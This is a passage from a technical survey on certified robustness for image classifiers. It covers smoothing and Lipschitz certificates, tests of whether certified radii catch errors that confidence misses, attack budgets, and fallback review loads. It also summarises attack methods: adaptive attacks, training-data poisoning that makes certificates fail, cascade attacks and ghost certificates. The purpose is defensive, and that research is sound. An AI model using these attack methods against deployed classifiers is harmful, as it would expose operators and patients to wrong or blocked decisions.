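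$$R_t = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(\bar{s}) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\right].$$

With σ = 0.5 and an average of $\bar{s}$ = 0.90, the score stays above 0.50 within a radius of 0.64 and above 0.70 within 0.38. In practice, $\bar{s}$ must be a lower bound calculated from the sampled scores. This basic version again ranks images by a single confidence score.

A second version also uses the spread of the scores. It takes several score levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_k$ and finds a lower bound $p_i$ on the share of copies that score at least $s_i$. Each share falls no faster than a vote share would, so after a change of size $r$ the average is at least

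$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (s_i - s_{i-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

Two images can have the same average score of about 0.80 but different scores across their copies. For the first image, at least 99% of the copies score 0.80 or a little more. For the second, 80% score 1 and the rest score 0. With σ = 0.5, a change of 0.5 could lower the second image's average to 0.44, but the first image's average would stay at or above 0.73. This version can therefore separate images with the same average confidence. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it certified clearly more images than the basic version.

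A certified confidence of 0.90 doesn't mean that the prediction has a 90% chance of being correct. Kumar and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee that the underlying model is calibrated, so a model that is overconfident on clean images can have an equally misleading certified score.

### Confidence levels that imply stability

An operator can also measure in advance how stable a model's predictions are at each level of confidence. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, do this with a large unlabelled sample. For each image, they record the model's confidence and the distance to the nearest change of class, measured by a verifier or an attack. For any confidence level κ, they then look up the smallest distance among the sampled images with confidence of at least κ.

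Suppose the sample contained only these five images:

| Confidence | Distance to a change of class |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.012 |
| 0.85 | 0.009 |
| 0.92 | 0.018 |
| 0.98 | 0.025 |

Among the five images, the smallest distance is 0.009 for a confidence of at least 0.80, and 0.018 for a confidence of at least 0.90. Five are far too few to support a guarantee. With 989,534 images, the theorem shows that for every confidence level that at least 1% of images reach, fewer than 1% of predictions at or above that level have a smaller distance than the one in the lookup. The whole procedure has a 1% chance of failing. With 31,635 images, the limit is 5% for levels that at least 5% of images reach. The required number of images doesn't depend on the image size, the number of classes or the network.

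This property is often called global robustness, though the term has another meaning. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), a model is globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, unless the model abstains on at least one of them.

The strength of the result depends on how the operator measures distance. A verifier gives a proven lower bound, but Blohm and colleagues used one only on MNIST networks, the largest with about 1.7 million parameters. For their CIFAR-10 networks they used an attack, which may miss a closer change of class. With an attack, the guarantee limits only how often that same attack would succeed at a smaller distance, and a stronger attack might succeed more often.

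In 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks, the results on unseen test images were consistent with the guarantees. The researchers suspect that many of the 19 exceptions came from a mismatch in the data, because they had made the large samples by adding noise to a smaller set of images.

The guarantee is very sensitive to such mismatches. Blohm and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two data sources. If this distance is Λ, the 1% limit becomes $(0.0001 + \Lambda)/(0.01 - \Lambda)$. A mismatch of 0.1% raises the limit to 12%, and one of 0.5% raises it above 100%.

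After this check, a deployed system can look up a distance from the confidence alone. But the result applies to clean images. An attacker can start with a low-confidence image and turn it into a high-confidence error, so high confidence on the received image doesn't show that the clean one was stable.

### What a certificate adds to confidence

Even when a certificate ranks predictions in the same order as the model's confidence, it expresses the score as a distance in input space. Doubling all of a model's logits leaves its predictions unchanged, but a margin of 2.0 becomes 4.0 and, with two classes, a confidence of 0.88 becomes 0.98. The Lipschitz constant also doubles, so the certified radius doesn't change. An operator can compare radii from two models in the same norm, or compare a radius with an attack budget. Neither comparison works with raw margins because, as Brau and colleagues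 stress, a large margin does not indicate robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small.

The certificate also gives a margin threshold for detecting attacks, as in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The accept-or-abstain rule then rejects every prediction whose margin is at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, which catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever method the attacker used.

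This guarantee needs a valid value of $L$. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a local estimate. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the budget, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks. At a budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the network to resist attacks reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

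## Testing whether certificates find errors that confidence misses

A certificate can find errors that the model's scores miss only if correct and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to have different radii. Two studies tested measures related to the certified radius and reached opposite conclusions. Neither used a worst-case certificate, so an operator should test for this difference on labelled data before spending compute on certificates for unlabelled predictions.

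### An estimated radius that beat confidence on CIFAR-10

*RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) scored each prediction by the ℓ∞ distance from the image to the nearest change of class. It estimated this distance with attacks, the main one of which takes the direction in which the model's loss rises fastest and searches along it for the smallest step that changes the class. Another direction may have a closer change of class, so the estimate is an upper bound on the true distance, whereas a certified radius is a lower bound. For example, if the true distance is 0.004, the attack might give 0.006 and a certifier 0.001.

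They also trained networks to make this distance more informative. Their method, radius-aware training (RAT), shifts each training image slightly before the network learns from it, making the image harder to classify if the network's current prediction is correct and easier if it is wrong. This is meant to move correct predictions away from the decision boundary and keep wrong ones close to it.

Combining RAT with the estimated radius gave an AUROC of 0.959 with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network reached 0.898 with softmax confidence and 0.913 with ODIN, the best of three other scores tested on it. OpenMix, a training method that needs 300,000 extra images, reached 0.955. These comparisons vary both the training and the score, but the last two columns below use the same network, so they isolate the effect of the score.

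| Collection and network | Ordinary training, confidence | RAT, confidence | RAT, estimated radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.847 |

The certified radius finds errors better than confidence on CIFAR-10, equally well or slightly worse on CIFAR-100, and worse on ImageNet. To catch 95% of the ImageNet errors, an operator would have to reject 53% of the correct predictions if using the radius, or 47% if using confidence. Much of the improvement over ordinary networks comes from the training, which also makes confidence better at finding errors.

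Ranking predictions by distance doesn't seem to require an accurate distance. On CIFAR-10, a linear approximation reached an AUROC of 0.957 at 825 images a second, while a more careful attack reached 0.963 at 18 images a second. Softmax confidence processed 952 images a second. An operator who only wants a ranking can therefore try an estimate before computing a proof, since a proof is useful mainly against attackers.

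Larger radii don't necessarily separate errors from correct predictions better, either. When Yan and Weng trained a ResNet-18 to resist attacks, the median distance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0033 for correct predictions and from 0.0002 to 0.0005 for wrong ones, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.83. On the wide network, the same kind of training raised the AUROC of the radius from 0.926 to 0.955.

### Stability under mild changes did worse than confidence

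Kalita and Singh tested whether predictions that survive their six mild alterations are more often correct. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged and to one minus the average change in confidence. They compared this score with softmax confidence in 201 evaluations on clean images.

| Models | Evaluations | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, consistency score | AUROC, class stability alone |
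|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer retrained | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, only the last layer retrained | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The deficit for the first group was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score requires seven model runs per image instead of one, and in practice it took 8 to 15 times as long.

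Class stability also added almost no information beyond the margin. Among images with similar margins, it had an AUROC of 0.535, compared with 0.515 for the size of the logit movement. Adding both measures to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

Averaging the model's confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image did beat ordinary confidence on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920 for a single copy. On the thirteen varied networks, the average only matched confidence. An operator with computing time to spare should include it in any comparison with certificates.

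### What could explain the disagreement

Yan and Weng's attack uses the model's gradient to search for the decision boundary and gives each image its own distance to that boundary. Kalita and Singh alter images without searching for the boundary, and most of their alterations leave the class unchanged. Many images therefore get a stability score of 1, and the score can't rank those images against each other.

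Training may also contribute, since RAT is designed to tie distance to correctness and Kalita and Singh didn't use it. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated radius reached 0.926 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and did worse than confidence on ImageNet even with RAT.

The third possibility is a weak baseline. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 ImageNet classifiers and found that simple changes to the logits clearly improved on softmax confidence for 58 of them. Their best method subtracts the mean logit $\bar z$, divides by the size of the resulting vector, and takes the largest value:

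$$\max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The operator chooses $p$ using labelled images, and fewer than 500 were enough on ImageNet. The EfficientNet-V2-XL classifier had an error rate of at least 5% at every coverage when Cattelan and Silva selected predictions by softmax confidence. After the change, it reached a 2% error rate at 55% coverage.

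Cattelan and Silva suspect that some training methods damage confidence by teaching the model to give less than full probability to the right class. One of these is mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Yan and Weng used mixup to train their RAT networks and did not tune the temperature of the softmax score. A better logit score might therefore close some of the gap on CIFAR-10.

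A weak baseline could also make a Lipschitz certificate look useful when it adds nothing. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, using the logit margin instead of softmax confidence avoided most of the damage to confidence without any tuning. On a Lipschitz network with similar damage, the certified radius would beat softmax confidence, but only because it ranks predictions in the same order as the margin.

### Accuracy among certified predictions on ImageNet

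Zargarbashi and colleagues also report results for full smoothing certificates in their proxy experiments. At σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the certified share was 70.06% and the certified accuracy was 56.08%, so 80% of certified predictions were correct (56.08/70.06).

Subtracting the results at neighbouring radii gives the approximate accuracy for each range of radius:

| Certified radius | Share of images | Correct and in this range | Accuracy in this range |
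|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | 8.7% | 3.9% | 45% |
| 0.14 to 0.25 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 48% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 10.3% | 6.0% | 58% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 9.1% | 6.5% | 71% |
| 0.75 or more | 45.5% | 41.1% | 90% |

The radius is clearly related to correctness. How much it helps depends on how the 80% compares with the accuracy over all images. Correctly classified images in the table make up 60.0% of all images. The 21.2% of images not in the table have no certificate even at radius zero, so overall accuracy lies between 60.0% and 81.2%. If accuracy on those images is no higher than the 45% in the lowest range, overall accuracy is at most about 70%.

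This still doesn't show that certificates find errors that confidence misses. With σ = 0.5, requiring a radius of 0.14 is the same as requiring a lower bound of 61% on the vote share, so the 80% accuracy is for predictions selected by one kind of confidence. A fair comparison would use the 70.06% of images with the highest softmax confidence, and the certificate would be the better guide if fewer than 80% of those predictions were correct. The published results compare the proxy with smoothing and don't include this test. Kumar and colleagues found little correlation between radius and softmax score, so the two rules could accept quite different images.

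The accuracy at a given radius also depends on the model. At radius 0.25, 83% of the residual network's certified predictions were correct, but only 70% were for a vision transformer with a denoiser. The transformer had certificates for more images, 79% compared with 65%.

### Where confidence is weak

Confidence is least helpful for finding errors among confident predictions. In Kalita and Singh's experiments with retrained last layers, about 600 of the 1,000 images in each run had a confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of those predictions were wrong. Among these predictions, the AUROC was 0.773 for the margin, 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.508 for class stability alone. Yan and Weng also found that every score became less accurate as they restricted the test to more confident predictions, but the accuracy of their estimated radius fell the least.

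*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains one source of confident errors. An image network represents each image as a list of numbers, called features, before calculating its logits. The paper's main transformer has 768 features, but confidence is a single number calculated from them. For any image, the features can change slightly in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on confidence. An image can therefore be unlike anything in the training data without getting low confidence.

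Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from the features, measures how far the rest lies from training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with confidence. They tested it on 77 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. The average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for the transformer, from 0.853 to 0.858 for a convolutional network, and from 0.832 to 0.841 for a network with weaker confidence. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 379 of 385 comparisons. These gains are small for a method designed to add information that confidence lacks, and CANARY still misses errors where the image looks typical of the wrong class.

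#### A change in the mix of classes

Some wrong predictions are stable because the training data contained few examples of the right class. Kalita and Singh tested networks on retinal scans with four possible diagnoses. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina, but the test set had equal numbers of each class. One network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. Adjusting the logits for the new class proportions raised the average share of drusen scans recognised across the models tested from 14% to 53%. An operator should rule out this simpler explanation before using certificates to look for confident errors.

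#### Noise

Kalita and Singh found two exceptions to their negative result, the first of which was image noise. On a standard collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's for the four kinds of noise. Average confidence on these images was 38 percentage points higher than accuracy. Blurring partly removes noise, and a score based only on the blur test reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Over all 19 corruptions, however, the consistency score was slightly worse than confidence (0.828 compared with 0.835).

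They also combined consistency and confidence in one statistical model. When they fitted this model to labelled images with the same kind of noise, consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13. The gain fell to 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images, and to 0.002 when they fitted it to images with all the other families of corruption. To benefit, an operator would need labelled examples of a very similar problem in advance.

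#### Attacks

The second exception was images altered by an attacker. When the attacker changed each pixel value by up to 2/255, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means attacked images usually had higher confidence than clean ones. The consistency score was also better at finding errors in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.32 for confidence.

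That attacker did not know about the consistency check. Kalita and Singh then tested an adaptive attack, which tries to change the class and keep the new class stable under the six alterations. They ran it on four of the networks at larger budgets, varying how much weight the attack gave to stability.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the class | AUROC for detecting attacked images |
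|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the highest weight, attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but few attacks changed the class. The middle weight is more worrying for an operator because at 8/255 most attacks succeeded and detection was much weaker. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of adaptive attack, so a better one might succeed more often and be harder to detect. The accept-or-abstain rule doesn't have this weakness against attacks within ε.

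### A test to run before paying for certificates

The operator needs labelled images from the intended setting that the model didn't train on. Part of this set is for tuning the confidence score, and the rest is for the test:

1. Calculate the AUROC of the tuned confidence score, the logit margin and the certified radius. All the scores must refer to the class that the system would output, which with randomized smoothing is the winner of the vote.
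2. Sort the predictions into narrow bands by the best score that needs no certificate, and calculate the AUROC of the radius within each band. If it stays near 0.5, the radius adds little to that score.
3. Accept the same number of predictions by radius and by confidence, and compare the error rates.
4. Repeat the comparison on attacked images and on images from a changed source.

For a Lipschitz network, the first three steps are unnecessary if the operator already uses the margin. For randomized smoothing, every image should get the same σ and the same number of copies, so that the radii are comparable.

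#### An invented example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and two certificates, P and Q, each certify 700 of the 1,000 at the attack budget. In each confidence band, P certifies as many predictions as Q.

| Confidence | Predictions | Errors | Certified by each | Certified errors, P | Certified errors, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 500 | 10 | 450 | 9 | 3 |
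| 0.90 to 0.99 | 200 | 20 | 150 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 200 | 30 | 80 | 12 | 6 |
| Below 0.70 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 700 | 44 | 20 |

Certificate P does not help find errors once confidence is known. Within each confidence band, certified and uncertified predictions have the same error rate, so the AUROC of P is 0.5 in every band. In the top band, for example, 9 of 450 certified predictions and 1 of 50 uncertified ones are wrong, which is 2% in both cases. Across all bands, certified predictions are wrong less often than uncertified ones, at 44 of 700 (6.3%) compared with 56 of 300 (18.7%). But the 700 most confident predictions contain only 30 errors (4.3%), so confidence does better at the same coverage.

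Certificate Q finds errors that confidence misses. In the top band, 3 of the 450 certified predictions are wrong, compared with 7 of the 50 uncertified ones. As a pass-or-fail score, Q has an AUROC of 0.81 in this band. Among all 700 certified predictions, the error rate is 2.9%, compared with 4.3% for confidence.

Q is better than confidence at choosing which 700 of the 1,000 predictions to accept. The overall AUROC alone would not show this, because it measures ranking across all 1,000 predictions, where confidence is slightly better (0.79, against 0.78 for Q, using the four bands as scores). The comparison within bands also shows that using both scores could help.

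The operator should still be careful with a result based on 100 errors. Q and confidence accept 600 predictions in common, and each accepts another 100 that the other rejects. The comparison depends on these last predictions, which include 11 errors for Q and 21 for confidence. A difference this large would arise by chance somewhat more than one time in twenty, so the operator should label more images before deciding to use Q.

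#### Repeating the test under attack and after a change in the data

For the attack test, the operator alters the labelled images by up to ε and recalculates every score. The operator should design the attack to produce high confidence in the wrong class when testing confidence, and a large radius when testing the certificate. If a successfully attacked image still has a certified radius of at least ε, the code is probably faulty, although certificates from randomized smoothing can fail in rare cases.

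Certificate P could still help decide which predictions to trust when images may have been attacked. If an attack stays within ε and leaves the true labels unchanged, the number of certified errors can't exceed the 100 errors made on clean images. But if an attack turns 600 correct predictions into confident errors, a confidence threshold could accept all 600.

To test the certificate after a change in the data, the operator needs labelled images from another scanner, clinic or season. They should keep the tuning and thresholds from the original data, because in operation there would be no labels to adjust them with. If the certificate helps on one changed source, the operator should test it on another before relying on it.

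## Setting the required radius and handling predictions that fail the check

To use certificates against attacks, an operator has to choose a norm and an attack budget ε, and decide what happens to predictions whose certified radius is smaller than ε. If ε is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover some real attacks, but raising it too far sends most predictions to a slower or more expensive process.

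### From a threat to a budget

The operator can start by listing what could happen to an input before it reaches the classifier and measuring how far each event would move the input. The table shows these distances for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise with standard deviation 0.01 | about 0.04 | about 0.55 |
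| Every value edited by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| One value edited from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White sticker covering 4 by 4 black pixels | 1.00 | 6.93 |

To measure sensor noise, the operator can photograph a fixed test object many times and calculate how far each image lies from the average. A certificate with that radius also covers the worst change of the same size, so an operator concerned only about noise could test random noisy copies instead.

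Someone who can edit the image file can set any pixel to any value, so the budget is a judgement about how large a change would go unnoticed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. If no person looks at the accepted images, an attacker doesn't need to keep the change invisible, and the budget has to come from some other limit, such as an automatic check on the file.

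Mangal and colleagues discuss two objections to such budgets. Real attackers don't have to stay within a norm bound, and few can control every pixel, although the certificate assumes they can. The researchers still defend resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, since a model that fails on these changes is unlikely to withstand less restricted attacks.

Certificates for small distances don't cover stickers or rotations. The sticker in the table moves the image by 6.93, far more than smoothing can usually certify, and even the slight rotation in Kalita and Singh's experiments moved images farther than that. Such threats need certificates designed for them. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

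### The cost of the wrong norm

A change of $t$ to each of $d$ values has an ℓ2 norm of $t\sqrt{d}$. An ℓ2 certificate of radius $r$ therefore covers changes of up to $r/\sqrt{d}$ to every value at once. In Theorem 2, Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for converting a radius $r_p$ in the ℓp norm into a guaranteed radius in the ℓq norm:

$$r_q = \min\left(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\, 1\right) r_p .$$

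For the 3,072-value image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5/55.4, or 0.009. That is 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, well below the 8 levels that researchers usually assume for CIFAR-10. The same ℓ2 radius guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius on larger images.

Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 also loses a lot. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one input value.

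Using more noisy copies doesn't solve this problem for smoothing, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change larger than the certified ℓ2 radius, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its prediction. A Lipschitz network can be certified directly in the ℓ∞ norm if the designer bounds its Lipschitz constant in that norm. Brau and colleagues' general formula then becomes $R = M/(2L)$. A bound of L = 1 in ℓ2 isn't enough, because the network's ℓ∞ constant could still be as high as 55 for the 3,072-value image.

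### Why attacked inputs need twice the radius

An attack within the budget can't change an accepted prediction, but it may reduce the certified radius below ε, so the system rejects a prediction it would otherwise have accepted. The clean image needs a larger radius to guarantee acceptance.

In a Lipschitz network, a move of length ε closes the logit margin by at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, so the certified radius falls by at most ε:

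$$R(\tilde{x}) \ge R(x) - \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \quad R(x) \ge 2\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; R(\tilde{x}) \ge \varepsilon .$$

With smoothing, a clean radius of 2ε is also enough to prevent forced rejection if the vote share $p$ is known exactly, because an attack of size ε changes $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most ε/σ, a result that Cohen and colleagues cite from later work. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the system accepts an image with a vote share of 69%, but a clean image needs 84% to be safe from forced rejection. Sampling error raises the required clean radius from 0.50 to about 0.54 if the attacked image is to pass 99.9% of the time with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001.

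The 2ε rule also holds for interval arithmetic, because the ranges for a box of inputs always lie inside the ranges for any larger box that contains it. Linear relaxation may use different lines for the two boxes, so its certified radius can fall by more than ε.

Suppose an operator computes radii for 1,000 clean, unlabelled images, and 80% of them reach ε but only 55% reach 2ε.

| Clean radius | Images | Result without an attack | What an attacker within ε can do |
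|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε or more | 550 | Accepted | Neither change the prediction nor force a rejection |
| From ε to 2ε | 250 | Accepted | Possibly force a rejection, but not change the prediction |
| Below ε | 200 | Rejected | Possibly change the prediction, but the system then rejects it |

The system rejects 20% of these images without an attack and at most 45% if an attacker alters all of them. The rate under attack may be lower than 45%, because a clean radius of 2ε guarantees acceptance but images with a smaller radius may also be accepted. With a clean error rate of 5%, the $e/c$ bound on errors among accepted predictions rises from 6.3% to 9.1% in the worst case.

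*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates such forced rejections on leading certified networks and shows that the problem remains with a complete certifier. Suppose a correctly classified image is 1.5ε from the nearest change of class, and an attacker moves it ε towards the boundary. It is now 0.5ε away, so even an exact check rejects it, although its prediction is still correct.

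#### Requiring less than the full budget

An operator could accept more predictions by requiring a radius $r$ smaller than ε. The classifier predicts one class throughout the ball of radius $R(x)$ around the clean image, and one class throughout the ball of radius $r$ around an accepted image. If $R(x) + r \ge \varepsilon$, the two balls share a point, so the classifier assigns both images the same class. An attack can therefore get a changed prediction accepted only if the clean radius is below $\varepsilon - r$.

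Suppose that 90% of the 1,000 images reach ε/2 and 67% reach 1.5ε.

| Required radius | Accepted without an attack | Accepted under any attack within ε | Images on which a changed prediction could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 80% | at least 55% | none |
| ε/2 | 90% | at least 67% | at most 10% |
| No check | 100% | 100% | at most 20% |

With a required radius of ε/2, the guarantee no longer applies to each prediction, because the operator can't tell whether the hidden clean image was one of the vulnerable 10%. An attacker who chooses which images to alter can also target the vulnerable ones.

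*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses the same overlap to prove that, with unlimited computing time, rejecting attacks of size ε is equivalent to classifying correctly under attacks of size ε/2. Tramèr applied this result to 14 published attack detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known, and later tests broke many of these detectors completely. This is a reason for operators to be sceptical of an uncertified detector that seems to handle large attacks.

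### What to do when a prediction fails the check

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide the responses into those that give a less useful answer and those that take more resources or give no answer. If the system rejects a share $a$ of predictions, its average usefulness $u$ and cost $c$ are

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}} .$$

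Suppose accepted predictions are right 95% of the time and a simple rule that handles the rest is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is 92% when the system rejects 20% of predictions and about 88% when it rejects 45%. If a person handles the rest, time matters more. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. At that ratio, the average input takes about 201 times as long as a single model run when the system rejects 20% of predictions, and 451 times as long when it rejects 45%.

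| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the prediction | The user can manage without an answer | An attacker can deny the service |
| Ask a person | Minutes or hours are available | Limited staff, and people also make errors |
| Run a costlier certificate | The first method was fast but coarse | No help if the prediction really is unstable |
| Take a safe action, such as stopping a vehicle or refusing access | One action is acceptable whatever the true class | Frequent use may be disruptive or dangerous |

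If a prediction fails the check, an operator can try a certificate that takes more computation, but it must apply to the same classifier. The operator can try interval arithmetic, then linear relaxation and finally exact verification, because all three prove facts about the same network. With smoothing, the operator can add noisy copies of the input at checks planned in advance, as in early stopping, or use ProxC's fallback mode.

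Switching to a second certified model when the first can't certify its prediction is unsafe, even if both certifiers are sound. Suppose model A classifies a clean image as "normal" without a certificate, so the system passes the image to model B, which certifies it as "abnormal". If an attacker alters the image so that model A certifies it as "normal", the system's answer changes from "abnormal" to "normal", and both answers have valid certificates.

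Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, attacked systems of this kind on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One system appeared to have a certified accuracy of 97%, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. The combined systems' accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of their best single model.

Weighted voting has been proposed as a sound alternative. The system outputs the class with the most votes, and certifies that prediction only if the class would still win after every uncertified model switched its vote to the runner-up. With three equally weighted models, two certified votes for "normal" are enough. Voting can certify more images than any one model, but only if the models have certificates on overlapping sets of images.

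### Planning the daily review load

Suppose a screening programme receives 2,000 images a day, radiologists review every rejected prediction, and each review takes two minutes. The unlabelled sample gives these loads:

| Situation | Reviews a day | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 400 | 13 |
| 200 images altered within ε, chosen at random | up to 450 | 15 |
| 200 images altered within ε, chosen from those with a clean radius between ε and 2ε | up to 600 | 20 |
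| Every image altered within ε | up to 900 | 30 |
| Every prediction fails | 2,000 | 67 |

Without an attack, ordinary variation would push the load above about 440 on only a few days a year. When the queue is full, uncertified predictions should wait or trigger the safe action. If the system accepted them instead, an attacker could fill the queue and then send in altered images.

The operator may be able to reduce the number of reviews by checking only one class. AIhub's *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) argues that certifying every class is unnecessarily broad for many real attacks. In the screening programme, the dangerous change is from "abnormal" to "normal", and radiologists already read every "abnormal" image. If the classifier labels 1,400 of the 2,000 images "normal" and 80% of those pass the check, certification adds 280 reviews to the existing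 600. Checking only "normal" predictions doesn't stop an attacker from turning them into "abnormal" ones to overload the radiologists.

### Attacks that make most checks fail

The case in the last row of the review table can occur if an attacker has influenced the model's training. Lorenz and colleagues trained networks in which a small mark on an image causes the certificate to fail. When the attacker controlled training on MNIST, none of the marked images were certified at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, compared with about 95% for a normal network. The network still classified 98.6% of the marked images correctly, and 94% of unmarked images were still certified, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

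An attacker who controlled only a little of the training data could carry out a similar attack. Poisoning 1% of the data reduced the certified share of marked MNIST images from 88.3% to 3.5% at a budget of 0.02. On traffic signs, with a network trained for certification, the share fell from 83.0% to 40.8% at a budget of 0.005.

In some MNIST networks trained for certification with large budgets, poisoning lowered accuracy on marked images but left most of their certificates in place. At a budget of 0.05, 93.6% of marked images still had certificates, but accuracy on those images averaged only 8.8% across the networks trained this way. Most of the certificates were therefore for wrong classes, and an operator could not have detected the problem from the certified share, which remained stable.

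Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against tampered models. Removing rarely active units and retraining raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for unmarked ones. The other two defences, which are meant to detect tampering, detected none. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. They would also like a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force a rejection. The share of clean images whose certified radius reaches 2ε provides such a limit for attacks within the budget, but not for a mark that moves the image farther.

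### Large certificates after changes beyond the budget

An attacker who exceeds the budget can also try to get a wrong class certified. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues altered correctly classified ImageNet images by ℓ2 distances of 2 to 10, concentrating the changes in the parts that mattered most to the classifier. One image had a certified radius of 0.40 for the correct class. After a change of size 4, it had a certified radius of 1.23 for a wrong class.

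When the attacker accepted any wrong class, the attack succeeded almost every time against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25. Against a smoothed transformer with a diffusion denoiser at the same noise level, success rates ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change to the image. The certificates for the wrong classes often had radii close to or above those of the original images, so an operator shouldn't treat an unusually large radius as extra evidence that an image is genuine.

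These certificates are valid, but the attacker changed each image by more than its new certified radius. Raising the required radius would therefore help only if it reached the size of that change. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 1.60, so no required radius can rule out a change of size 2.

Failed attacks can still disrupt the service by making the classifier abstain. When Vo and colleagues tried to force a particular wrong class with changes of size 2, a smoothed classifier built on one network abstained on 84% of the images at σ = 0.5, but on only 8% at σ = 0.25 or 1.0.

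In a user study, people judged these images more natural than those from an earlier attack in 58% to 74% of comparisons. The study didn't test whether people could tell these images from unaltered photographs, so it gives little guidance on how large a change a reviewer would miss.

### Reducing what an attacker can do

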